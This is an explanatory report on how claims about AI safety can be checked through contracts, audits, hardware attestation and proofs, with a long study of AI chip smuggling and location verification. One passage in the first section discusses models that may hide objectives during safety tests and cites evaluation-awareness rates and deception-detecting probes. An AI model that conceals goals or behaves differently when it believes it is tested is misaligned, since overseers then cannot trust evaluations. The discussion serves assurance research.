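# Contractual warranties and verifiable evidence in AI safety assurance

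## What a promise, an inspection, an attestation and a proof can each show

AI safety assurance is the practice of giving people who did not build an AI system, such as customers, insurers, regulators or foreign governments, good grounds for believing claims about its safety. Few of them can examine the system themselves, and its developer depends on other firms for chips, buildings and data. A statement that the system is safe therefore rests on an assurance chain, the linked claims of suppliers, developers and evaluators. Some of these claims come with evidence that an outsider can check, while others come only with a contract that settles who pays if the claim is false.

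### One model and the claims behind it

Claude Fable, a large language model from the American company Anthropic, is a convenient example because Anthropic publishes a lot about it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the current version shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, describes in some 200 pages how the company built and tested the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the newer card's account of training.

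Anthropic trained the model on web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. It reports that its web crawler follows the instructions website owners post for crawlers, and that the company conducts "due diligence" on its training data. Website owners can check the first claim in their server logs, at least if the crawler identifies itself accurately. Outsiders have no record they can use to check the second.

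The table follows the supply chain from the chips to the customer. The developer's and evaluator's claims come from the system card. The evaluator is METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The other rows give typical claims because contracts for hardware and data are mostly private.

| Link | Safety claim | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | The chips went to the buyer and the country on the order. | Export authorities |
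| Server maker | The servers contain those chips, and nobody has tampered with them. | Compute provider |
| Compute provider (a company that rents out AI chips in its data centres) | Our staff cannot copy the model. | Developer |
| Data supplier | The text comes from the sources we list, and we had the right to sell it. | Developer |
| Developer (Anthropic) | The risk from the model's ability to automate AI research is low. | Customers, regulators, the public |
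| Evaluator (METR) | Our own tests are consistent with that assessment. | The same groups |
| Customer | Our product runs on the model that the developer tested. | The customer's clients and regulators |

A true claim in the table can stop being useful if a claim higher up is false. Fable and Mythos 5.1 have identical model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Fable's extra protection against misuse comes from safeguards that Anthropic adds around those weights. A thief who copied the weights from a data centre would have the model without the added safeguards, so even accurate tests of those safeguards by Anthropic would not apply to the stolen copy. The evaluator's row has a different weakness, because Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house and wrote the sentence about METR's findings in the card's summary.

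### What the contract terms mean

A warranty is a contractual promise that a stated fact is true or will stay true, with a remedy, usually money, if it is not. A representation is a statement of fact that one party makes for another to rely on, often before they sign anything. Auditors also use the term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, uses it for formal statements in which company staff assert certain facts. An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses from a named cause, such as a copyright suit by someone outside the contract. An audit right allows one party to examine the other's records, systems or premises to check whether it is keeping its promises.

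A company that buys an AI service may want most of these at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "no-train" clause, which forbids the provider to train its models on the customer's data, together with audit rights, warranties about where the training data came from, and an indemnity for the customer against lawsuits over the model's output. The list in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) adds known limitations, notice of model updates, and remedies for unmet obligations. The paper also states that two firms can divide tasks and liability between them as they like, but their contract cannot remove a role that the EU's AI Act assigns to one of them on the facts.

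Buyers do not always get such terms. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), providers are likely to resist them for AI agents because the main risk is that an agent does something unexpected, and nobody can price that risk well. Regulators can give buyers more bargaining power by requiring regulated firms to secure performance outcomes from their suppliers.

Of the four terms, only the audit right is meant to produce information about whether a claim is true. Suppose a hospital sends patient letters to an AI service whose provider has accepted a no-train clause. If the provider trains on the letters anyway, the hospital won't notice, because the service works as before. The hospital is entitled to damages from that day, but it can't pursue them until somebody discovers the breach, and no payment removes the letters from the model. If the hospital could have checked beforehand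 how the provider handled its data, it could have withheld the letters. Being able to check beforehand, rather than only seek damages afterwards, matters most when money can't repair the harm.

A warranty still carries some information. A provider that would lose a lot if its promise were false has a reason to check its facts before signing, and a refusal to sign is a warning.

### Three ways of checking

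In an inspection, people examine documents, machines or buildings, or interview staff. How much they learn depends on their time and access. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At the lowest, a small team spends a few weeks on one system and takes the company's representations largely at face value. It can find glaring gaps between policy and documentation, but not intentional concealment. At the highest, several independent teams make unannounced visits and take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, aiming to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive them. Rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the lowest level and several million dollars a year for either of the top two. The highest level was not yet feasible in January 2026. Inspectors also remember the secrets they see, which makes companies and governments reluctant to let inspectors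 in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the possibility of using AI auditors instead, whose memory the parties could wipe after the visit.

Hardware attestation replaces an inspector's visit with a statement from a chip, signed with a key that the manufacturer built into it, which identifies the chip and the software it has loaded. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, a reference document for internet engineers, distinguishes the attester, which produces evidence, from the verifier, which appraises it, and the relying party, which decides whether to trust the attester. A bank's computer, as the relying party, might refuse to transact with a machine that fails the appraisal. In AI, attestation can let two parties who distrust each other check something without revealing their secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a developer and an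 evaluator who agree on a piece of code, feed it a private model and a private set of test questions, and learn only the final result. The Board adds that this confidentiality would probably not withstand every state-level attacker. Whoever accepts the signature must also trust the company that made the chip and its keys. The Board cites experts who disagree widely about whether hardware checks could ever serve rival states, with views ranging from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

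Cryptographic proof relies on mathematics, so the verifier need not trust the machine that did the work. The simplest building block is the cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint that a developer publishes to fix a file's content without revealing it. If the developer later produces a different file, the fingerprints will not match. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly, while revealing nothing else about its inputs. A developer could in principle commit to its weights and then prove that those exact weights gave a certain score on a test. The verifier must still trust the cryptography and the software that implements it. The proof also would not show whether the developer serves the same weights to its customers, or whether the test was any good.

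No single method covers the whole chain. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats every verification tool as imperfect and proposes combining tools so that one makes up for another's weakness. For example, before a verifier accepts a chip's signature, an inspector can confirm that nobody has opened the chip's case.

### Four questions to ask of any claim

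- What exactly does the claim assert?
- Who can check it?
- Whom must the checker still trust?
- What does a false claim cost the party that made it?

The customer's claim in the table, that its product runs on the model the developer tested, does badly on all four. A model's name may not even identify which model the claim refers to. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for successive versions of its model since May 2024. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studied nine developers that sell access to their own models, including Anthropic and OpenAI. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one in its safety documents. Six had terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or that restrict competitive use in ways that may discourage outside tests.

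Abraham and Bucknall looked only at public documents and ordinary customer access, so an auditor with more access might get further. At their second level, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors compare statistical signatures of the audited model and the deployed one. Without such access, even professionals struggle to identify the model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes testers of the earlier Claude Fable 5 who could not readily tell whether that model or a weaker one was answering, because Anthropic passed some of their prompts to the weaker model. So the customer has to take the developer's word. The contract determines the consequences for the developer if its word is false, and a customer who repeated it in good faith may face an angry client.

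### When the fear of paying is enough

If nobody can check a claim in advance, the other side may still rely on it when breaking the promise would be bad business. A simple condition captures this. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it supposes a party that calculates coldly and knows when it is in breach. A promise deters a breach if

p × min(D, C, A) > G

Here p is the chance that someone detects the breach, D is the damage it does, C is the liability cap (the contract's limit on how much one party can recover from the other), A is the promisor's assets, and G is the promisor's gain from the breach. The injured party can recover at most the smallest of D, C and A, because it can't claim more than its loss, exceed the cap, or collect more than the promisor owns.

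Suppose a compute provider saves $5 million by skipping a security measure it promised, and the resulting theft of a model does $500 million of damage. The contract caps the provider's liability at $20 million, which it has the assets to pay. The provider then has a financial reason to keep its promise only if the chance of detection is above 25%. At 10%, its expected liability is $2 million, less than the $5 million it saves. At 50%, its expected liability is $10 million.

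When the chance of detection, p, is only 10%, two changes could make breaking the promise unprofitable. Checking raises p. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a months-long audit costs roughly $1 million or more, which would be cheap here if it raised p above 25%. The law can raise C, for example if courts refuse to enforce the cap. With no cap and a provider worth at least $500 million, even a 10% chance of detection means an expected cost of at least $50 million, ten times the gain.

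But checking would not be enough if the cap were $4 million, because the provider would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught. The same is true of a provider with only $4 million in assets, and changing the law on caps would not help in that case.

The condition also covers only deterrence. A 50% chance of detection satisfies it, but if the provider omits the measure through carelessness, its customer can still recover at most $20 million of a $500 million loss. The formula leaves out lost reputation and lost business, which may well exceed the cap for a large provider.

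### Things, processes and judgements

Whether anyone can check a claim depends a good deal on what it is about. Some claims are about facts concerning a thing, such as where a chip is or what a file of weights contains. Others are about facts concerning a process, such as which code ran on the chip or whether a developer tested a model before releasing it. The claim that a model is safe is a judgement. An attestation or a proof can provide direct evidence about things and processes, but it can support a judgement only through an argument.

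The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly considers that outsiders can verify the amount and location of computing power, the origin of training data, and compliance with testing procedures, now or in the near future, but that many properties of the models themselves are hard to verify even for the companies that build them. Chips are the easiest place to start because, as Harack and colleagues point out, physical assets are easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms. To verify training, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running part of it to check whether it matches the developer's account. Evaluations could run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor where the machine's operator cannot read or alter what runs. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this idea to safety benchmarks.

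A chip's signed statement that a model passed a safety test does not establish that the model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of behaviour can establish that a model has some capability, but not that it lacks a hidden objective. A model that conceals the objective during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. This worry has some basis in current models. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic rated 43% of the transcripts as cases in which the model inwardly treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. That figure does not show that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, and cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea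 of the size or direction of the effect.

Informed people can also accept the same test results and still disagree about the risk. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's risk determinations a matter of "vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides. He thinks most of the decisions are good. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's second threshold for biological risk, but disputes its decision on one of the thresholds for AI autonomy. He points to METR's estimate that AI had sped up research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold. Signing the test results would not have settled that dispute.

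A developer can make a safety claim depend less on judgement by claiming less. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the absolute claim that a system is acceptably safe for some purpose from the marginal claim that it is at least as safe as an earlier version on particular benchmarks. The marginal claim is nearly a fact about a process, since an outsider with access could run both versions and compare the scores. It is also safer to warrant, because both parties can tell what would count as a breach. Evidence from inside the model might reduce the reliance on judgement further. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The experimenters had access to the model's weights and activations, which independent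 verifiers lack under current rules.

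## Where exported AI chips end up: certificates, inspections and location checks

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries, because it fears that the chips would strengthen their armed forces. Buyers in Southeast Asia face looser rules. The restrictions therefore depend on the claim, made near the start of the assurance chain, that the chips went to the buyer and country on the order and stayed there. This should be easy to check, since chips are physical objects with a location.

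Smugglers have nevertheless moved many chips. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview from October 2026, Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. That is as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. Her interviewee, Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, warns that such estimates are very uncertain because they extrapolate from just over ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Nobody knows whether undetected smuggling makes up half of the total or nine tenths.

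Feldgoise also points to the number of times a chip is resold. The companies that design AI chips often don't sell to the final user. A chip may go to a server manufacturer, then a distributor, then a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. C4ADS (2026) mapped the routes still in use and found that they include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

### What a buyer's signature is worth

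An end-user certificate is a buyer's signed statement of who will use exported goods, where and for what. It takes the buyer almost no effort to produce. The seller can use it to prove to the authorities that it asked, but nothing in the certificate helps the seller check whether the statement is true.

In March 2026, US prosecutors announced two separate cases involving false statements of this kind. The details below are allegations, and the law presumes the defendants innocent.

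The Department of Justice describes the larger case in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The defendants are a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, a general manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The department does not name the manufacturer, but CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identifies it as Supermicro, which is not charged. Supermicro says the alleged conduct broke its policies.

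According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, at the defendants' direction. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Servers worth at least $510 million went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

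The manufacturer had a compliance team whose job was to prevent this. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly got the orders approved with false records that named the buyer as the end user. So some of the people who vouched for the buyer worked for the seller. Internal approval is much less reliable when the people who want the sale also supply the evidence.

The other case ended without a shipment. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, an American businessman ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, purportedly for a company in Thailand. He signed a certification that they were not destined for China. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that need a licence for export to China. In January 2024 he paid over $20 million towards the order. He then asked the server company to copy two associates into an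 email thread about a compliance review, one of whom ran a company based in China. The server company objected and said it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread.

In February the chip maker tried and failed to verify the Thai end user. CRN, which obtained the indictment, reports that the server company put the order on hold and refunded the deposit because the chip maker's employees were suspicious. CRN gives a smaller figure for the order, 232 servers worth about $61.8 million. In April 2024 the businessman allegedly tried again with a different Thai company, a new end-user certificate and an order for 500 servers, but that order also failed.

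Nvidia, which CRN identifies as the likely chip maker, told the magazine that the case shows its due diligence works well. Somebody did investigate beyond the certificate and act on what they found. But the alleged conspirators had drawn attention to themselves, and an anonymous tipster sent the US Commerce Department screenshots of their emails in early 2024. One failed order is weak evidence of how often such enquiries succeed, because the orders that got through are not counted.

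A false certificate matters more after it is discovered, because it gives prosecutors a signed and dated false statement. The most serious charge in the Supermicro-linked case carries up to 20 years in prison. That penalty applies even when the buyer is a shell company with no assets to pay damages. The weak term in the deterrence condition is the chance of detection, which can't be very high if hundreds of thousands of chips got through. The gains are also large. In the Thailand case, one defendant's draft message to possible partners mentions "millions of dollars in profits per order".

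Some of the cost also falls on shareholders, who signed nothing. Supermicro's shares fell from $30.79 to $22.56 after the two announcements, and the company faced a class-action lawsuit over its statements about sales to China. The export rules are meant to protect the United States, which has no contract with the buyer, and a fine or criminal sentence would not recover the chips.

### What an inspection can establish

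The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export rules. Its tools include end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer before or after shipment to see whether the buyer is genuine and the goods are where they should be. Officials also use trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and companies' voluntary disclosures. The bureau has few officials for this work, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its resources as extremely constrained. Manufacturers also conduct their own site visits.

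According to the Supermicro-linked indictment, when the manufacturer came to audit the Southeast Asian buyer in August 2025, the real servers had already left for China. The defendants had allegedly set out thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of the manufacturer's servers, where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real ones. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, the broker and an associate allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and packed them into the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether it succeeded.

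A visitor who counts boxes and reads stickers learns only that objects with the right shape and labels were at a certain address on a certain day. This check exposes a buyer who has nothing to show, but a buyer of $2.5 billion worth of servers could afford enough replicas to pass it.

Inspections would reveal much more if inspectors tested the machines. Asking each machine to run a program would expose dummies, which can't run one. A working chip can also report its built-in identity in signed form, which inspectors could compare with the sales records. This would expose a buyer who moves one set of genuine servers from warehouse to warehouse ahead of the inspectors and changes the stickers each time.

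Nor would inspectors have to test everything. If a fraction *f* of the servers is fake and the inspectors pick *n* of them at random, the chance that they pick at least one fake is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If half the servers are fake, ten tests have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. If only 5% are fake, the inspectors need 59 tests for a 95% chance. In the alleged scheme the real servers were gone, so a few tests would probably have been enough, provided the inspectors, not the buyer, chose the machines.

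It is normal to find boxed servers awaiting installation in a warehouse, which may lack the power and cooling to run them. Inspectors could take a few machines to a place where they can switch them on, but this would make the visit longer and more expensive.

Advance notice also weakens inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the term "periodic" audits in a bill before Congress. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, or the buyer can rearrange the site first. The indictment supports this argument, because the dummies needed new labels before the Commerce Department arrived, and an unannounced inspection might have caught the relabelling.

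Even a surprise visit with thorough testing only shows where the chips were that day, and the buyer can move them afterwards.

### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification can repeat the check every day without sending anyone. It times a chip's signed reply to a trusted server, which sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from that server.

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
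2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result. (A later section explains how chips do this.)
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.
4. It converts that time into a maximum distance.
5. Whoever keeps the register of chips compares the result with the place where this chip is supposed to be.

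The random number prevents anyone from recording a reply in advance and playing it back. The conversion in step 4 uses a simple bound:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

The division by two is there because the signal has to travel both ways.

Suppose a chip answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in 10 milliseconds. Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, at about 300,000 km per second, so the signals cover at most 3,000 km there and back, and the chip is within 1,500 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, which would lower the limit to 1,000 km, but a cautious verifier would not rely on that figure because a smuggler might use a faster radio link. The nearest part of China's mainland is about 2,000 km from Kuala Lumpur, and the island of Hainan is almost 1,900 km away, so the chip is in neither, whatever equipment its owner has. It could still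 be in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand.

Cables take detours, networks get congested and the chip needs time to sign, so the real distance is usually well below the bound. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by adding delay, but can't remove any. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow reply is only weak evidence of where it is. If congestion stretched the 10 milliseconds to 30, the bound would grow to 4,500 km and take in much of China, even if the chip had never left Kuala Lumpur. The landmark can reduce this error by sending many requests and using the fastest reply.

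The maximum allowed response time depends on how close the landmark is to the border. The distances below are approximate, measured in a straight line from each city to the nearest point of mainland China or Hainan.

| Landmark in | Distance to China | Slowest reply that rules out China, at light speed | The same, at fibre speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,970 km | 13.1 ms | 19.7 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 1,880 km | 12.5 ms | 18.8 ms |
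| Bangkok | 830 km | 5.5 ms | 8.3 ms |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 0.9 ms | 1.4 ms |

A data centre in Singapore or Malaysia can easily meet the requirement if there is a landmark in the same city. In Hanoi, the chip would have to receive the number, sign it and return it in under a millisecond. Additional landmarks help, because the chip must be within the permitted distance of all of them, but the result may still be inconclusive near a border.

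Satellite positioning is more precise than timing-based checks, but IAPS's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged timing harder to fake. Timing also works where GPS does not, such as deep inside a data centre.

### What the timing misses

A chip can't answer a location ping while it is in a crate, switched off for repairs, or in a data centre deliberately kept off the internet. Pings therefore can't follow a chip along a smuggling route, and they will rarely detect it in China, because a smuggler has no reason to let it reply from there. They can show that a chip has stopped replying from where it should be, but someone has to decide how long a silence is acceptable. A 30-day limit, for example, would give a smuggler a month before anyone investigated, while a two-day limit would leave the verifier spending much of its time investigating broken servers.

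A more serious problem is that a smuggler might extract the chip's signing key. The method depends on the signature coming from inside the chip. A smuggler without the key could put an ordinary computer next to the landmark to relay messages to the real chip in China, but the delay would reveal the relay. If the smuggler has extracted the key, that computer can sign the random numbers itself and will pass every test while the chip works in Shenzhen. Smugglers have physical access to the chip, and Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with such access could potentially extract its key.

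Their remedy is to identify graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual kind of AI chip, by a fingerprint of the hardware instead of a stored key. In small tests, their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with an accuracy of up to 100%. It is hard to know how accurate it would be in a large fleet. If the method wrongly rejected one genuine chip in 1,000, a trial with 100 chips would have about a 90% chance of showing no errors. The same error rate in a fleet of 100,000 would produce about 100 false alarms in every round of checks.

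Location is also only one of the things the export rules are meant to control. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is from checks on who has access to it and on what they use it for. A chip that responds quickly enough to pass a location check in Kuala Lumpur may still be rented over the internet by a customer in China.

### Comparing the methods by cost

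The most thorough comparison of these methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen and published in September 2026. They sorted the possible methods into five categories:

- physical inspections, in which somebody visits the site;
- mail-in inspections;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation mechanisms, which include satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings.

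They then judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. A video call would fail because the viewer cannot physically examine the servers. A call from the buyer's warehouse in August 2025 would have shown rows of servers with the right stickers.

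To choose between the two remaining methods, inspections and pings, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

This result is striking, but it is weaker evidence than the number of scenarios suggests. The simulation varies the assumptions of a single model, so its ten million runs show that the ranking holds under every combination of assumptions the researchers tried, but not that the model resembles real smuggling. The ranking is plausible on general grounds, because inspectors have to travel to every site and their cost grows with the number of sites, while a landmark can ping thousands of chips for little more than it costs to ping one. CSET likewise expects pings to scale better as companies deploy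 more chips.

Estimates of the absolute cost have become more cautious. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial".

CSET's researchers describe the shortcomings of location checks as significant and think policymakers have paid too little attention to them. CSET does not conclude that pings should replace inspectors. The researchers expect the checks to produce leads for investigators and to make smugglers spend money on evasion. That expense might deter some smugglers, although Tavenner reports Feldgoise's view that nobody can know how many.

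An example with invented numbers shows the value of a lead. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites with American AI chips, chips have gone missing from 20 of them, and BIS can make 50 visits a year. If it picks sites at random, it will visit one of those 20 on average. Now suppose pings flag 60 sites, of which 15 have missing chips and 45 only have network trouble. Fifty visits to flagged sites would find 12 or 13 of the 15. Even though three-quarters of the flags were wrong, each visit would be about twelve times as likely to find missing chips. The pings would not flag the other five sites, where smugglers had extracted the keys.

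CSET recommends that regulators let companies use whichever method they prefer for a trial period, after which BIS could mandate the best one or leave the choice open. It also recommends that a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, be responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales. A third party certified by BIS should run the landmarks, because a chip maker would have a conflict of interest in collecting evidence against its own customers.

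### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has started to require location checks of some customers without waiting for a law. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, will have to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs so far. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after shipment. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that calls the overhaul a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came a day before chief executive Jensen Huang was due before Congress.

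The requirement turns an optional product into a condition of doing business, so a missing report becomes a reason to ask questions. When the tool is voluntary, a smuggler can choose not to install it, and nobody can conclude anything from the lack of a report.

Nvidia's announcement does not explain how the tool determines location, so it is less clear how much its reports prove. The tool may time signed replies from independent landmarks, as the ping-based checks do, or it may rely on software that the customer controls, which would make it closer to the inventory tools that CSET found insufficiently secure. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

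The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so it does not cover universities or trading companies that claim to be buying servers for their own use. In the Thailand case, the chip maker could not confirm that the alleged buyer existed as an end user. Such a buyer would be unlikely to call itself a neocloud if that meant more checks.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of check for exported AI chips in general. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would require chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

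It is not yet law but has a good chance of passing. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. At a Senate hearing the same day, Huang acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

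The Act's effect would depend largely on the Commerce Department. Rehman quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether somebody has diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and on-site audits count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and pings. A company attestation here means a written declaration, not a chip's signed reply. If the department accepted such declarations on their own, the law would mostly produce more end-user certificates.

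In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but CSET independently reached a similar conclusion, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that an update to the chips' firmware, their built-in low-level software, would be enough to add the function. The objection that the requirements are untested is fairer, and a trial period like the one CSET proposes would address it.

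Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that tracking does not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. A chip may have several owners over its life, and a reseller may not know where it went next. This is a problem for any scheme in which each owner reports for itself, which is why CSET wants one body to keep track of every chip's intended location. Legitimate owners would then have to register each move, and a calculation based on landmarks and inspectors' salaries can easily leave out the cost of that paperwork.

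Offline data centres are harder to accommodate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that their owners could choose periodic on-site audits instead of pings. This would protect legitimate users with good reasons to stay disconnected, but it would also give smugglers a plausible excuse for not answering pings. Enforcement would then depend again on audits like the one in August 2025. The exception would be safe only if inspectors arrived unannounced and switched the machines on.

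Other critics worry about surveillance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that a ping reveals a chip's approximate region but nothing about the models or data on it. It adds that operators already monitor far more, such as each chip's power consumption and temperature. It also says the Act would not require a "kill switch" or make chips stop working outside a permitted area. This answer is convincing about the ping itself, but IAPS suggested that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted locations, once the hardware allows it. A foreign buyer deciding whether to depend on American chips for ten years may reasonably worry about what a later law could add.

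## Who rents computing power and what it is used for

A customer in China can still use a chip that passes every location check by renting it over the internet from a compute provider. US export law allowed this for years. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the position to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

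Sales were more tightly controlled than rentals. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, even outside China. BIS confirmed this on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). So a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company. The same guidance (BIS, 2026) did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop what they were already doing.

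Less than six months later the US government changed its policy. According to the BIS (2026) press release, a rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies getting round the restrictions through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries.

### What a provider now has to know

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

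The duty falls first on the chip seller, but it also applies to the provider. If a provider bought chips to serve permitted customers and later takes on a large Chinese customer, the rule covers that change of use. Providers that already had such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

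990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more operations than this poses systemic risk, so the threshold applies to customers much smaller than the leading developers.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share resources and balance work as a unit. A customer might try to stay below it by renting 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers. If the customer connected the five sites with its own software, they might count as linked, but none of the providers could easily find out.

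To apply the rule, a provider must know how much computing power a customer uses and where the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. Sometimes it must also know what the computing power is used for, because recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, as Stan reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

Failing to ask is not a defence under US export regulations, which treat awareness that something is highly likely as knowledge of it. Officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a passage of the rule that requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners.

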